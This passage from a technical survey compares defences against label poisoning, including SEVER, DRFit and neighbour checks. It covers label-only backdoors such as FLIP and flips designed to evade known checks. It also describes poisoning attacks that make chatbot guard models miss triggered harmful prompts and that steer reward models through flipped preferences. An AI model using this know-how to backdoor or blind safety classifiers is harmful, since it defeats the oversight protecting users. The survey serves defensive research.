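*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that uses both directions and labels. An example's gradient describes how strongly the example pulls on each of the model's parameters and in which direction. The method trains the model as usual, computes every example's gradient and subtracts the average gradient from each. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, scores each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction, removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. It repeats these steps several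 times.

A rough calculation shows why the direction matters. Suppose correct examples have gradients with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the attacker controls a share η of the examples, whose gradients are all shifted by a in the same direction. This moves the average gradient by about ηa and adds about ηa² to the variance in that direction. If the filter removes examples until the extra variance is no more than σ², a can be at most σ/√η, so the attacker can move the average by at most σ√η, or 0.1σ when η = 1%.

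Now suppose the filter only removes examples whose gradients are unusually long. With d parameters, a normal gradient has a length of about σ√d, so the attacker's gradients can be this long too and all point in one direction. They then move the average by ησ√d. With 5,000 parameters and η = 1%, that is about 0.7σ, seven times as much, although no single example looks unusual. DRFit has a similar weakness, because it gives two sets of 200 flips the same weights if their losses are the same, even when one set all pulls the same way and the other set's pulls cancel.

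SEVER's main theorem covers an adversary who inspects the data and chooses a share η of the examples to replace. If the gradients of the good examples have variance at most σ² in every direction, the method finds parameters at which the true average gradient is at most of order σ√η, regardless of the number of parameters. For logistic regression, under further conditions on the features, the true average loss is then within η^(1/4) of the minimum, up to constants and logarithms. Cutting η to a sixteenth therefore only roughly halves the bound.

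Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on spam from the Enron email collection, with 4,137 training messages and 5,116 features. The attacker added fabricated examples amounting to 1% of the data. Under the worst attack tested, SEVER's error was 7.3%. The other defences, which included removing the examples with the highest losses, had worst-case errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. Without an attack, the error was 3%.

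With 3% fabricated messages, SEVER's error rose to 13.5% in the worst attack. Some fabricated messages had no gradient at first because the model classified them correctly, so SEVER could detect them only after removing others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in the six attacks that had exploited this. On artificial data with 1.5% fabricated examples, some attacks raised the loss-based filter's error above 30%, while SEVER's error stayed close to the 5.8% measured without poisoning.

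These tests support looking at gradient directions, but an attacker who can invent examples tends to be easier to detect from gradients than one who flips labels in a small group. Suppose that 240 of the 400 advertisements carry the false label and that ordinary training has learned these proportions. Each false label then pulls with a strength of 0.4, and each true label pulls the other way with a strength of 0.6. If SEVER picked out this direction, it would remove the true labels first, because their scores would be higher (0.36 against 0.16). More likely, it wouldn't pick out the direction at all, because the group is only 0.4% of the data and adds little to the overall variance. SEVER therefore has the same local majority problem as DRFit.

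### The guarantee for tilted risk

DRFit's objective within a class is a negatively tilted risk. Aminian and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of risk that doesn't require errors to be random. Their theorem assumes the training data come from a distorted distribution, and it bounds the gap between the tilted risk on these data and the average loss under the true distribution. The bound depends on how far apart the two distributions are. Changing a share η of the labels separates the distributions by at most 2η in the measure used. Ordinary average loss has no such bound when individual losses can be arbitrarily large, so the tilt provides some protection.

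The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distorted distribution. It therefore covers an attacker who decides in advance to relabel 60% of all investment advertisements, but not one who inspects the training set and picks the most damaging flips. The proof also requires a finite set of classifiers (though Aminian and colleagues describe ways to extend it) and a bound on how large the losses typically are. The theorem does not cover DRFit's class totals or complexity penalty.

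Part of the bound remains however much data there is. Suppose that the root mean square loss is at most 1 for every classifier considered, under both distributions, and that the attacker flips 1% of the labels. With unlimited data, the bound on the gap is then

1/α + 0.02 × α × e^(1/α).

At α = 1.17 the bound is 0.91, which is useless because a classifier that always answers "50%" has an average loss of only 0.69. The best choice, α ≈ 7, lowers the bound to 0.30, but DRFit then hardly reweights anything. A bound of 0.30 also leaves ample room for a blind spot, because the average loss over all texts would rise by less than 0.02 if the filter gave each of the advertisements only a 1% chance of being harmful.

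### Estimates that shrink to nothing

Statisticians also measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can make an estimate meaningless. An estimate can break down by growing without limit or by shrinking to zero. Dong and Guo (2020) examine both possibilities in *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression*.

A complexity penalty keeps the estimate from growing without limit. If all parameters are zero, a two-class model gives every label a probability of one half, so the average loss is ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the labels are. Parameters whose penalty alone exceeds this can't be the minimum. The same reasoning covers DRFit when every ρ is 1, because the reweighting penalty is zero for equal weights, and neither it nor the losses can be negative. With n examples, ‖θ‖² is at most 2n ln 2/λ. This bound rules out very large parameters, but a filter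 can have a blind spot with parameters of ordinary size.

Shrinking the estimate to zero is easier. Dong and Guo show that an attacker can do it by replacing 2p examples, where p is the number of features. For each feature, the attacker places two examples at the same extreme value, one with each label. If the model relies on that feature at all, one of the two has an enormous loss. With 20 features and 100,000 examples, 40 replacements are enough to make the model give every input the same probability.

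A label poisoner can't create such extreme examples, so they need to make many more changes. In the earlier one-feature example, where the class means are 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1, the plain model's slope is zero when the average of yx is zero. Random flips bring that average to zero only when half the labels are wrong. An attacker who flips the examples farthest from zero on their own class's side needs to flip only about 21% of the labels.

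These are blatant flips, which DRFit ought to handle well. At α = 1.17, its objective is lower for a steep slope in the right direction than for a slope of zero (0.54 per example against 0.69, leaving out constants). But DRFit begins with a burn-in of ordinary training, which here moves the slope towards zero. At a slope of zero, every example has the same loss and therefore the same weight, and DRFit's objective has a local minimum. If the burn-in runs to the end, DRFit never starts to reweight the examples.

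## What happened in experiments when the attacker knew the defence?

Defences that stop ready-made attacks often do much worse against an attacker who has planned around them. The evidence comes from defences related to learned reweighting, since none of these experiments used DRFit, RRM or tilted risk. Several experiments did test the loss on the recorded label, the signal that all three methods depend on.

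### Attacks designed around filters

In the classic example, from spam detection, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied defenders who delete suspicious examples before training a linear classifier. Their paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, considered five filters, each of which removes the most suspicious 5% of every class. One filter removes the examples with the highest losses under a model trained on all the data. Two measure how far an example lies from the centre of its class, in different ways. The fourth measures its distance from its nearest neighbours, and the fifth its distance from the main directions in which the data vary.

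Older attacks ignored the five filters and failed against them. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past all five. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attacks did less damage on some datasets, and one attack hardly affected a classifier of handwritten ones and sevens.

The loss filter fails for the same reason that DRFit can fail on a group of similar texts. The poisoned examples are close together, so the model learns to fit them and their losses fall. Koh and colleagues also looked for "decoy" parameters, which give a model that fits the training data well but does badly on new data. They then looked for examples that would lead training to that model. These examples can have low losses under the decoy model, so deleting high-loss examples doesn't remove them.

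This attacker writes the added examples, features included, so the error rates don't carry over to label poisoning. A label poisoner has to find a cluster in the existing data because they can't create one. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that an attacker can craft poison that scores low on any measure of anomaly a filter uses. Someone who only flips labels can lower that score only by choosing among existing examples, so how far they can lower it depends on the data. Geiping and colleagues' own defence trains on simulated poison, an idea that FLORAL, the method of Bal and colleagues, applies to labels.

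Koh and colleagues also warn that a stronger complexity penalty can make the defender more vulnerable. A heavily penalised model is less able to fit a few poisoned examples without changing its other predictions, so it may have to move its whole boundary. In the toy case of the investment advertisements, a large λ instead helped the defender by stopping the filter from learning a special rule for one group. The effect that matters more probably depends on whether the attacker wants a high overall error or a blind spot.

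### A backdoor made only of labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack that Dey and Islam examine. FLIP relies on the fact that a training example affects a model only through the parameter updates it causes. An attacker who could edit images would add the trigger to pictures of trucks and label them "deer". FLIP looks for false labels on unedited images that together cause nearly the same updates as those edited pictures would.

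The attack first trains a model on data with a conventional backdoor and records how the parameters change. It then replaces the clean images' labels with adjustable probabilities, one for each class, and tunes them until a training step on the clean images resembles the recorded step. Finally, it converts the probabilities back into ordinary labels, flipping only the labels whose probabilities most strongly favour a wrong class. With 2% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped, the trained model assigned 99.4% of triggered images to the attacker's class, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

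A variant of FLIP also works when a teacher model supplies the labels. A teacher with a conventional backdoor did not pass it on to a student trained on clean images, and the trigger worked on only 0.2% of the student's inputs. Jha and colleagues passed one on by using FLIP's method to optimise the teacher's probabilities.

### The poisoned model's own losses

Dey and Islam tested what a defender without trusted labels can do about FLIP. They trained a standard network, ResNet-32, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 after flipping 1,500 labels (3%). They did this for four pairs of classes, with triggers meant to make the network classify trucks as deer, dogs as cats, cars as trucks and cats as dogs. Without a defence, each attack succeeded on at least 94% of triggered images.

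The check that needs the least computation ranks the labels by the finished model's loss, which DRFit uses to compute its weights. Such rankings are often scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The loss scored 0.893 for trucks and deer and 0.757 for dogs and cats, so for dogs and cats a wrong label had a lower loss than a correct one about a quarter of the time. To catch 90% of the flips by deleting the images with the highest losses, a defender would also have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images for trucks and deer (30% of all correctly labelled images) and 29,393 (61%) for dogs and cats.

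DRFit would keep those images at reduced weight instead of deleting them, so it could do less harm. But changing α can't correct the ranking. DRFit ranks each class separately, and in the dog-and-cat attack 1,499 of the 1,500 wrong labels are "cat". Real cats are among the harder CIFAR-10 images to classify, so many correct "cat" labels probably have high losses too. The wrong labels may therefore stand out less within that class than in the whole dataset.

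Dey and Islam's neighbour check counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours carry a different label. It worked much better with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, than with the poisoned model's own features. For dogs and cats, the AUROC was 0.967 with DINOv2 and 0.546 with the poisoned model, a ResNet-32. It was 0.995 with features from the same ResNet-32 trained on correct labels. A real defender doesn't have those correct labels, but the comparison shows that the check failed on the poisoned model because training had rearranged its features to fit the false ones. The poisoned model's losses still identified flipped labels better than its features did (0.757 against 0.546).

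The prototype check compares each image's features with the average features of every class. It treats an image as suspicious if its features are closer to another class's average than to that of its recorded class. Since wrong labels distort the averages, the check first averages each class, then drops the 20% of images furthest from that average and averages the rest.

The table shows how many correctly labelled images each method deletes to catch 90% of the flipped labels. SPECTRE and activation clustering are established defences that search the poisoned model's internal features.

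| Method | Trucks to deer | Dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the poisoned model | 14,382 | 29,393 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Prototype check on DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |

Dey and Islam also retrained the network on the images that remained after each defence. In the truck-and-deer attack, the prototype check deleted 2,981 images and cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose to 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a network trained on correct labels. In each of the other three attacks, the retrained network still classified about 24% of triggered images as the attacker's class.

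### Better detection, worse model

Choosing the check with the best detection score is risky for a defender. In the dogs and cats comparison below, every check deleted 2,728 images. Average precision, another measure of ranking, gives more credit for putting wrong labels at the very top. Confident Learning is a standard method for finding label errors.

| Check on DINOv2 features | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
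|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, by count | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbours, by similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototype, plain averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Prototype, trimmed averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

The two neighbour checks have the highest AUROC, but they leave more than twice as much of the attack in place as the prototype checks do. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, including tens of thousands of images that no defender would delete, while the retrained model depends on which images were in the top 5%. Average precision predicts the outcome better. It still puts the two prototype checks in the wrong order, but the 2.7-point gap between them is about as large as the variation between training runs.

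The same caution applies to DRFit's success at detecting random errors among the cars and planes. A network can usually tolerate the random errors a detector misses, because they are scattered. But an attacker who has chosen label flips that work together may need only some of them to go undetected.

### When the attacker knows the check

Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's features, scoring rule and code. The attacker used only flips that would stay below a chosen suspicion score. In the dog-and-cat attack, the prototype check found 1.4% of the flips selected to evade it, while the cruder neighbour count found 58.5% of them.

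Those flips targeted the prototype check, so the 58.5% doesn't show how the neighbour count would do against an attacker trying to evade it. But the neighbour count is harder to evade. At the same level of stealth, the attacker could place 579 flips below the prototype check's limit but only 5 below the neighbour count's. A count out of 20 changes in coarse steps, so an attacker has less to optimise against than with a continuous score. DRFit's weights are continuous functions of the loss, so in this respect they resemble the prototype check, which failed.

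In a further test, the defender deleted 5% of the data and retrained. Switching to a check that the attacker hadn't prepared for made little difference. When the attacker chose flips to evade the neighbour count, the attack success rate was 13.8% if the defender used that check and 15.8% if they switched to the prototype check. When the attacker chose flips to evade the prototype check, the rate was 24.2% with that check and 22.2% with the neighbour count.

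Catching more flips also no longer produced a measurably better model. The neighbour count removed 45.0% of the flips aimed at the prototype check, and the prototype check removed 28.4%. The retrained models differed by only two points, which is too little to distinguish from chance with three training runs per setting.

Deleting data lowered the success of these attacks by only 4 or 5 points compared with no defence. This implies that the attacks would have succeeded less than 30% of the time with no defence, compared with 94.7% for the original attack. The attacker had given up most of the attack's success to stay hidden. Much of the benefit of a check may therefore come from discouraging label flips.

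How much an attacker has to give up depends on the classes. For each pair of classes, Dey and Islam counted the images that could carry the false label without more than half of their neighbours disagreeing. They found 265 dogs that could pass as cats, but no trucks that could pass as deer. When an attack on trucks and deer had to stay within that limit, its success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. But the count didn't predict how much of an attack would survive, since pairs with 72, 82 and 265 such images all ended up at about 24%.

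These counts assume that the neighbours' labels are correct. Flipped labels in the same region can hide one another, so the attacker can flip more labels undetected than the counts suggest. If 240 of the 400 investment advertisements carry the false label and their neighbours are effectively random members of the group, a correctly labelled advertisement will on average have a different label from 60% of its neighbours. A rule that deletes any text whose label differs from those of more than 10 of its 20 neighbours would remove about three quarters of the correct labels and an eighth of the false ones, raising the share of false labels in the group from 60% to about 84%. Using features learned without the labels doesn't prevent this, because the rule still compares labels that the attacker has corrupted.

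The experiments covered one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and one flip budget. DINOv2 features already separate the CIFAR-10 classes very well, and they may be less useful for kinds of data DINOv2 hasn't seen. The defence-aware attacker could choose which labels to flip but not which class to change them to, and didn't redesign the underlying attack to be stealthier, so a better attacker could do more damage. Dey and Islam tested only deletion. They name down-weighting and robust losses as obvious next steps, since deletion has stopped helping by that point.

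### Losses during training

The losses in these tests came from a network that had trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and had largely fitted the false labels. DRFit starts reweighting much earlier. If the false labels still have high losses at that point, DRFit can reduce their weights before the network memorises them. The losses may then separate false labels from correct ones better than a fully trained network's losses do.

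FLIP may still be difficult to defend against. It uses steps recorded early in training, because Jha and colleagues found that later steps diverge from the path the victim's model takes. The false labels therefore have much of their effect early in training, and for part of that time DRFit would still be weighting all examples equally.

Other optimised flips can also make early losses misleading. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a network on correct labels and tracked which wrong class fitted each image worst during training. They then flipped the labels with the most extreme results. Individually, such blatant flips should have almost no effect under DRFit. But there were a great many of them, and they clustered far from the class boundaries, where they could resemble a consistent rule.

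The table shows the best test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for random errors and for BadLabel's flips. Co-Teaching, DivideMix and ProMix try to pick out the correctly labelled examples, and SOP learns a separate correction for each training example.

| Method | 20% random | 20% BadLabel | 40% random | 40% BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.2 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 58.8 |
| Co-Teaching | 89.2 | 80.4 | 84.8 | 56.8 |
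| DivideMix | 96.2 | 84.8 | 95.1 | 58.4 |
| ProMix | 97.4 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 48.4 |
| SOP | 96.2 | 85.0 | 95.6 | 66.3 |

DivideMix is 15 points more accurate than ordinary training with 40% random errors, but has no advantage with 40% BadLabel flips. It sorts the labels into a low-loss and a high-loss group and treats the low-loss group as correct. This fails against BadLabel because the network learns the false labels first. After five epochs at this noise level, the false labels tended to have lower losses than the correct ones. If the same happened during DRFit's burn-in, the first set of weights would favour the false labels, and further training would reinforce that error.

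Zhang and colleagues designed the flips against ordinary training, so this attacker didn't know any of the defences in the table. But the flip budgets ran from 20% to 80%, far more than most label poisoners could manage. The results are weak evidence about a budget of 1%, and even at 20% ProMix lost only about two points.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence, Robust DivideMix, which nudges every label in the direction that raises its loss. Early in training, this raises the losses on false labels more than those on correct ones, so the method can pick out a mostly correct subset to start from. It reached 86.7% accuracy when BadLabel had flipped 40% of the labels. However, they designed it for these flips and didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the nudging step.

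### Weights based on an example's neighbours

Some defences weight the examples by their surroundings instead of their losses. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, did this for support vector machines, a kind of classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Their weights depend on local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If an example's k nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁ to r_k, with r_k the largest, the estimate is

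LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i/r_k)].

For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives about 1.7. For neighbours at 10, 11, 12 and 13, it gives about 7.9, because they are all almost equally far away. A text with a false label is typically far from other texts with that label and close to texts in the other class. If the distances were the two sets above, the ratio of the same-label estimate to the other-class estimate would be about 4.6 for a text with a false label and 0.2 for one with a true label.

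The method calculates this ratio for every example, after a transformation that separates the classes better. It then compares how common that ratio is among correct labels and among flipped ones, and converts the result into a weight between 0.1 and 1. The defender has to know roughly how the ratio is distributed in both groups. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest estimating this by flipping some labels on purpose, but in their experiments the defender already had both distributions, which is a considerable advantage.

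The experiments covered five ways of choosing flips on six small datasets, with up to 30% of the labels flipped. The weights lowered the average error in all 30 combinations, usually by less than five percentage points. The largest gain was on handwritten digits, where flips chosen to tilt the boundary produced an average error of 17.1% without weights and 6.6% with them. In some cases a method that does the opposite, spreading influence more evenly over all the examples, worked better. On simulated radio data, the same kind of attack left an error of 37.7% with the weights and 22.8% with that method.

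Flips far from the boundary did more harm than borderline ones on all six datasets, with or without the weights. The weight formula predicts the opposite for DRFit. This result doesn't refute that prediction, because the weights here never fall below 0.1 and don't depend on the loss, but it shows that the best flips against one weighting rule may not be the best against another. The evidence is mixed even for unweighted support vector machines. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) reports that optimised flips pushed the error to almost 50% on two datasets, but infers that flips far from the boundary may generally not affect non-linear support vector machines.

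When 30% of the labels were wrong, the weights became much less useful because the ratios for flipped and correct labels overlapped so much that the method gave most examples the same low weight. Weerasinghe and colleagues suspect that flipped examples now had other flipped examples among their neighbours. An attacker could cause this within a small group of examples with far fewer flips.

A similar method for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, compares each example's dimensionality with that of its neighbours. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) report in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* that it reduced mean squared error by up to 76% compared with an undefended model.

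Paudice and colleagues relabel an example, rather than reweight it, when enough of its neighbours disagree with its label. With 20% of the labels flipped, this brought a linear classifier back to roughly its clean accuracy on two datasets and close to it on a third. They expected the attacker to flip labels far from the decision boundary, where the surrounding labels make the flips easier to detect. They left attackers who try to avoid detection to later work.

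In the classification tests of dimensionality-based weights, the attackers knew the training data and the classifier's settings, but not the weights. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest building the dimensionality measure into the attack as a next step. The corresponding experiment for DRFit would let the attacker use the reduced objective to choose which labels to flip, then train with the full method, including burn-in, and measure the error on the inputs the attacker targeted.

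## What changes when the classifier's job is to catch rare harm?

Reweighting can make a harm filter worse even without an attack, because correctly labelled examples of a new or unusual kind of harm tend to have high losses and so get less weight, just as mislabelled examples do.

### Correct labels on unusual harm

Suppose all 3,000 harmful texts in the running example are correctly labelled, and 50 of them are threats in a code the filter hasn't learned yet. The filter gives the label "harmful" a probability of 0.05 on these 50 and 0.9 on the other 2,950. In ordinary training, each coded threat pulls on the model's score 9.5 times as hard as a typical harmful text, which is how the model would learn the code. DRFit at α = 1.17 gives each coded threat a weight of about 0.09, so it pulls about 20% less than a typical harmful text. RRM with γ = 1 drops all 50.

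The constraint on class totals protects rare classes, but it doesn't prevent this because coded threats are a rare kind of text within a class. The class "harmful" keeps its total weight of 3,000, but coded threats account for only about 4 of that instead of 50. The company could give coded threats their own class only once it knew they existed.

Zetterqvist and colleagues show several correctly labelled digits that DRFit gave low weights, and warn that setting α too small loses too much information. They also write that DRFit works "without any sacrifice in performance". That fits their results on cars and planes, but those two classes are equally common, and average accuracy would hardly change if the network stopped recognising a few odd-looking planes.

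### Most flagged labels are correct

On cars and planes, DRFit correctly identified 90% of the wrong labels and 90% of the correct ones. A cut-off with the same rates would produce 1,800 correct flags and 9,800 false alarms in the running example. For at least half the flags to be right while still catching the same 1,800 wrong labels, the cut-off could flag no more than 1.8% of the correct labels.

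The two classes differ sharply. The table assumes uniform random errors and the same 90% rates in both classes.

| Recorded label | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,746 | 294 | 86% |
| Harmless | 54 | 9,506 | 0.6% |
| Both | 1,800 | 9,800 | 16% |

Flags on texts labelled "harmful" are mostly right, because random errors put so many harmless texts into that small class. But an attacker who wants harmful texts to get through labels them "harmless". If the only wrong labels were on 240 investment advertisements relabelled as harmless, and the cut-off caught 90% of them, it would flag 216 false labels along with about 9,700 correct ones. Even the 90% is optimistic, because this attacker would choose false labels that keep their weight.

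The 294 correct "harmful" labels with low weights are a tenth of all the correct "harmful" labels. Low weights aren't assigned at random, so those 294 could include every coded threat in the dataset, whereas losing a random tenth would do little damage.

### What rare examples contribute

Research on long-tailed data, in which a few kinds of example are common and many are rare, suggests that this loss is hard to avoid. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model may have to memorise the labels of rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. If the training data contain only one example of a rare kind, nothing else in the data confirms its label. A learner can't tell whether it is a useful example or a mistake, so it has to memorise both or neglect both.

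Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory on real images. They define the memorisation of example i as

P(correct on i when trained with i) − P(correct on i when trained without i),

where "correct" means that the model predicts the recorded label. To estimate this for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data.

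About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Some were unusual and others were mislabelled. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The difference is small, but it means the images hardest for a network to predict contributed more to test accuracy than average ones, even with the mislabelled images included.

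Feldman and Zhang also looked for test images that depended heavily on particular training images. They found 1,462, about 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on just one training image. If a reweighting method gives no weight to that one image, the network will probably misclassify the test image that depends on it.

Tracking losses during training may help separate unusual examples from errors. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that random label errors produce erratic losses, while the losses on under-represented groups stay consistently high. Its method gives high-loss examples more weight, yet it still beat the alternatives when 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong at random. DRFit doesn't use this difference, and the difference might disappear under attack, because false labels concentrated in one group can also produce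 consistent losses.

Selecting training examples by loss can fail badly on rare classes. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained networks on skin images from seven classes of very unequal size, with 20% of the labels wrong and the errors depending on the image. In two rare classes, the correctly labelled images had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in other classes. Co-Teaching, which trains on low-loss examples, discarded every correctly labelled image in those two classes early in training and ended with zero accuracy on both.

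For a second dataset, Ma and colleagues thinned out a collection of tissue images until the largest class had 100 times as many examples as the smallest. With 20% of the labels wrong, Co-Teaching ended at 87.6% accuracy and ordinary training at 82.5%, but Co-Teaching did worse on the rare classes. CDR, which restrains the parameters that seem to be fitting noise instead of selecting examples, reached 87.1% and beat ordinary training in every class. With 50% of the labels wrong, though, CDR fell ten points behind Co-Teaching.

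Co-Teaching also did badly with real labelling errors. On retinal photographs labelled by community health workers, its final accuracy was 38%, against 46% for ordinary training. The photographs were graded on a five-point scale from normal to proliferative disease, and Co-Teaching failed completely on the two most severe grades.

Using one threshold for every class is part of the problem. *CARE* (2026) points out that a model is typically less confident about rare classes, so a single threshold rejects a disproportionate share of their correct labels. It also notes that rare classes often have more wrong labels, so giving them extra weight can amplify errors.

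### Random errors in toxic comments

Chen and colleagues tested RRM on a task close to the running example. They used about 148,000 Wikipedia comments, of which 3% were toxic, and changed between 1% and 20% of the training labels at random. A model that labels every comment harmless would be 97% accurate, so they measured the area under the precision-recall curve instead of accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the filter flags. The area summarises the trade-off between the two across all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that ranks comments at random scores about 0.03 here.

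| Labels changed | Ordinary training | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.586 | 0.671 |
| 5% | 0.397 | 0.434 |
| 10% | 0.255 | 0.282 |
| 20% | 0.172 | 0.186 |

RRM did better at every noise level, but its lead shrank from 0.084 to 0.014. Because toxic comments are so rare, even a small error rate can make many of the "toxic" labels wrong. If the label changes were spread evenly across all comments, about a quarter of those labels were wrong at 1% noise and almost 90% at 20%. Neither method produced a usable filter at the highest noise level.

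Dropping high-loss examples may help with a rare class when label errors are random, but the evidence comes from one dataset and one small network. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so the 0.014 lead could be chance.

The test also provides little evidence about missed harm, because about 97% of the random changes relabelled harmless comments as "toxic". An attacker trying to get abuse past the filter would relabel toxic comments as harmless. Chen and colleagues also merged the original dataset's six categories, which included threats and identity hate, into one. Separate figures for each category would have shown whether RRM learned common insults at the expense of rare threats.

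### Moderation, spam and malware filters

The labels for these filters come from staff, paid outsiders and users' reports, and honest errors are common. *Protect* (2025), which describes a commercial system for screening AI inputs and outputs, cites controlled studies in which about 5% of posts were mislabelled when context was ignored. The same remark can be friendly in one conversation and abusive in another, so these errors cluster on particular kinds of text.

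Gupta and colleagues showed that flipping chosen labels can open a blind spot in a comment classifier, but other tests measure only the overall damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) finds that flipped labels clearly worsen standard performance figures, while backdoors barely change them. But its indiscriminate label attacks didn't aim to create a blind spot, and its models were simple classifiers of digits and clothing.

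*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attack made when the model is used instead of when it is trained. These models classify a new row of data by relating it to labelled rows supplied alongside it. The attacker relabels some malicious rows as benign and leaves their other values unchanged. A reweighting penalty can't help here, because there is no training run in which to lower the false labels' weight. The paper measures the damage by overall accuracy on clean test data, which would barely fall if the model missed one rare type of malicious activity.

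Chen and colleagues' experiment with toxic comments did try down-weighting in a moderation filter, but only against random errors.

### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier, often a language model, that screens the prompts a chatbot receives and the answers it gives. People label some of its training data and other models label the rest. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on WildGuardTrain, a public dataset in which people marked prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then sorted the unsafe texts by type of harm and type of jailbreak (an attempt to get round a chatbot's safeguards). Texts marked safe were automatically labelled "benign", so a harmful prompt that an annotator wrongly marked safe would get further wrong labels without another check.

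In *Protect*, a Google model proposed corrections to existing labels, and the developers checked samples of them. This can fix many honest mistakes, but it gives one model influence over the whole dataset. Sampled checks could easily miss a consistent error on a rare kind of prompt.

Labels for guard models are least reliable on the prompts that matter most. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, the larger collection that includes WildGuardTrain. The new labels matched the original ones on only 72% of the prompts, and most disagreements were on adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants.

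Ferrao and colleagues found the 28% mismatch among prompts to which other classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so it isn't an error rate for the whole collection. Not every mismatch is a mistake either, since the new annotators agreed with one another only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the errors aren't random, so DRFit's theorem doesn't apply. An attacker could also hide false labels among these disputed prompts, where they would look like ordinary disagreements.

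A small amount of poisoned data can severely damage a guard. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a process that retrains a guard on newly discovered jailbreaks and their automatically generated variants, an approach Anthropic uses in its safeguards. Poisoning 1% of the training data made the guard block up to 100% of the harmless prompts in a targeted group, such as those in a particular format. A different attack made it miss up to 96% of harmful prompts that contained a trigger.

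These attackers controlled the content of some training examples but could not change labels directly, so the figures don't carry over to a label poisoner with a 1% budget. Part of the damage is similar, though, because the guard learns from texts that don't fit their labels. When the attack targeted particular academic subjects, the guard wrongly blocked an average of 77.8% of questions on those subjects and 4.7% of questions on others. All the guards had reached at least 90% validation accuracy on each type of jailbreak, so they would have passed the usual check.

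Huang and colleagues tested two defences, neither of which used reweighting. The first, a screening model, missed about 10% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. The second generated the variants with a model trained to resist manipulation. It cut the share of professional law questions that were wrongly blocked from 98% to zero, although the attackers had not adapted to it. DRFit might add little in this setting, because poisoned examples could easily outnumber clean ones among texts in an unusual format.

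### Labels that record a preference

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The model learns to predict these choices, and developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used alternative, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In both cases, flipping a label means swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

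Stanford Human Preferences infers its comparisons from Reddit votes, while UltraFeedback takes them from an AI model's judgements. Anyone with enough accounts could sway the votes, and a single compromised model could mislabel a whole dataset.

According to *SAFER* (2025), earlier research manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of preference labels and got past conventional defences. It also cites an attack that planted a harmful backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of comparisons. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calculates how few flips an attacker needs to steer a reward model towards a chosen target. Its method can also replace an existing set of flips with a smaller one that produces the same reward function. The paper notes that existing defences give limited protection.

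Down-weighting has been tried here against chosen flips, with mixed results. It builds on a property that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses to design attacks. Let ψ be the list of features that describes an answer to a given prompt, and let

v = ψ(preferred answer) − ψ(rejected answer).

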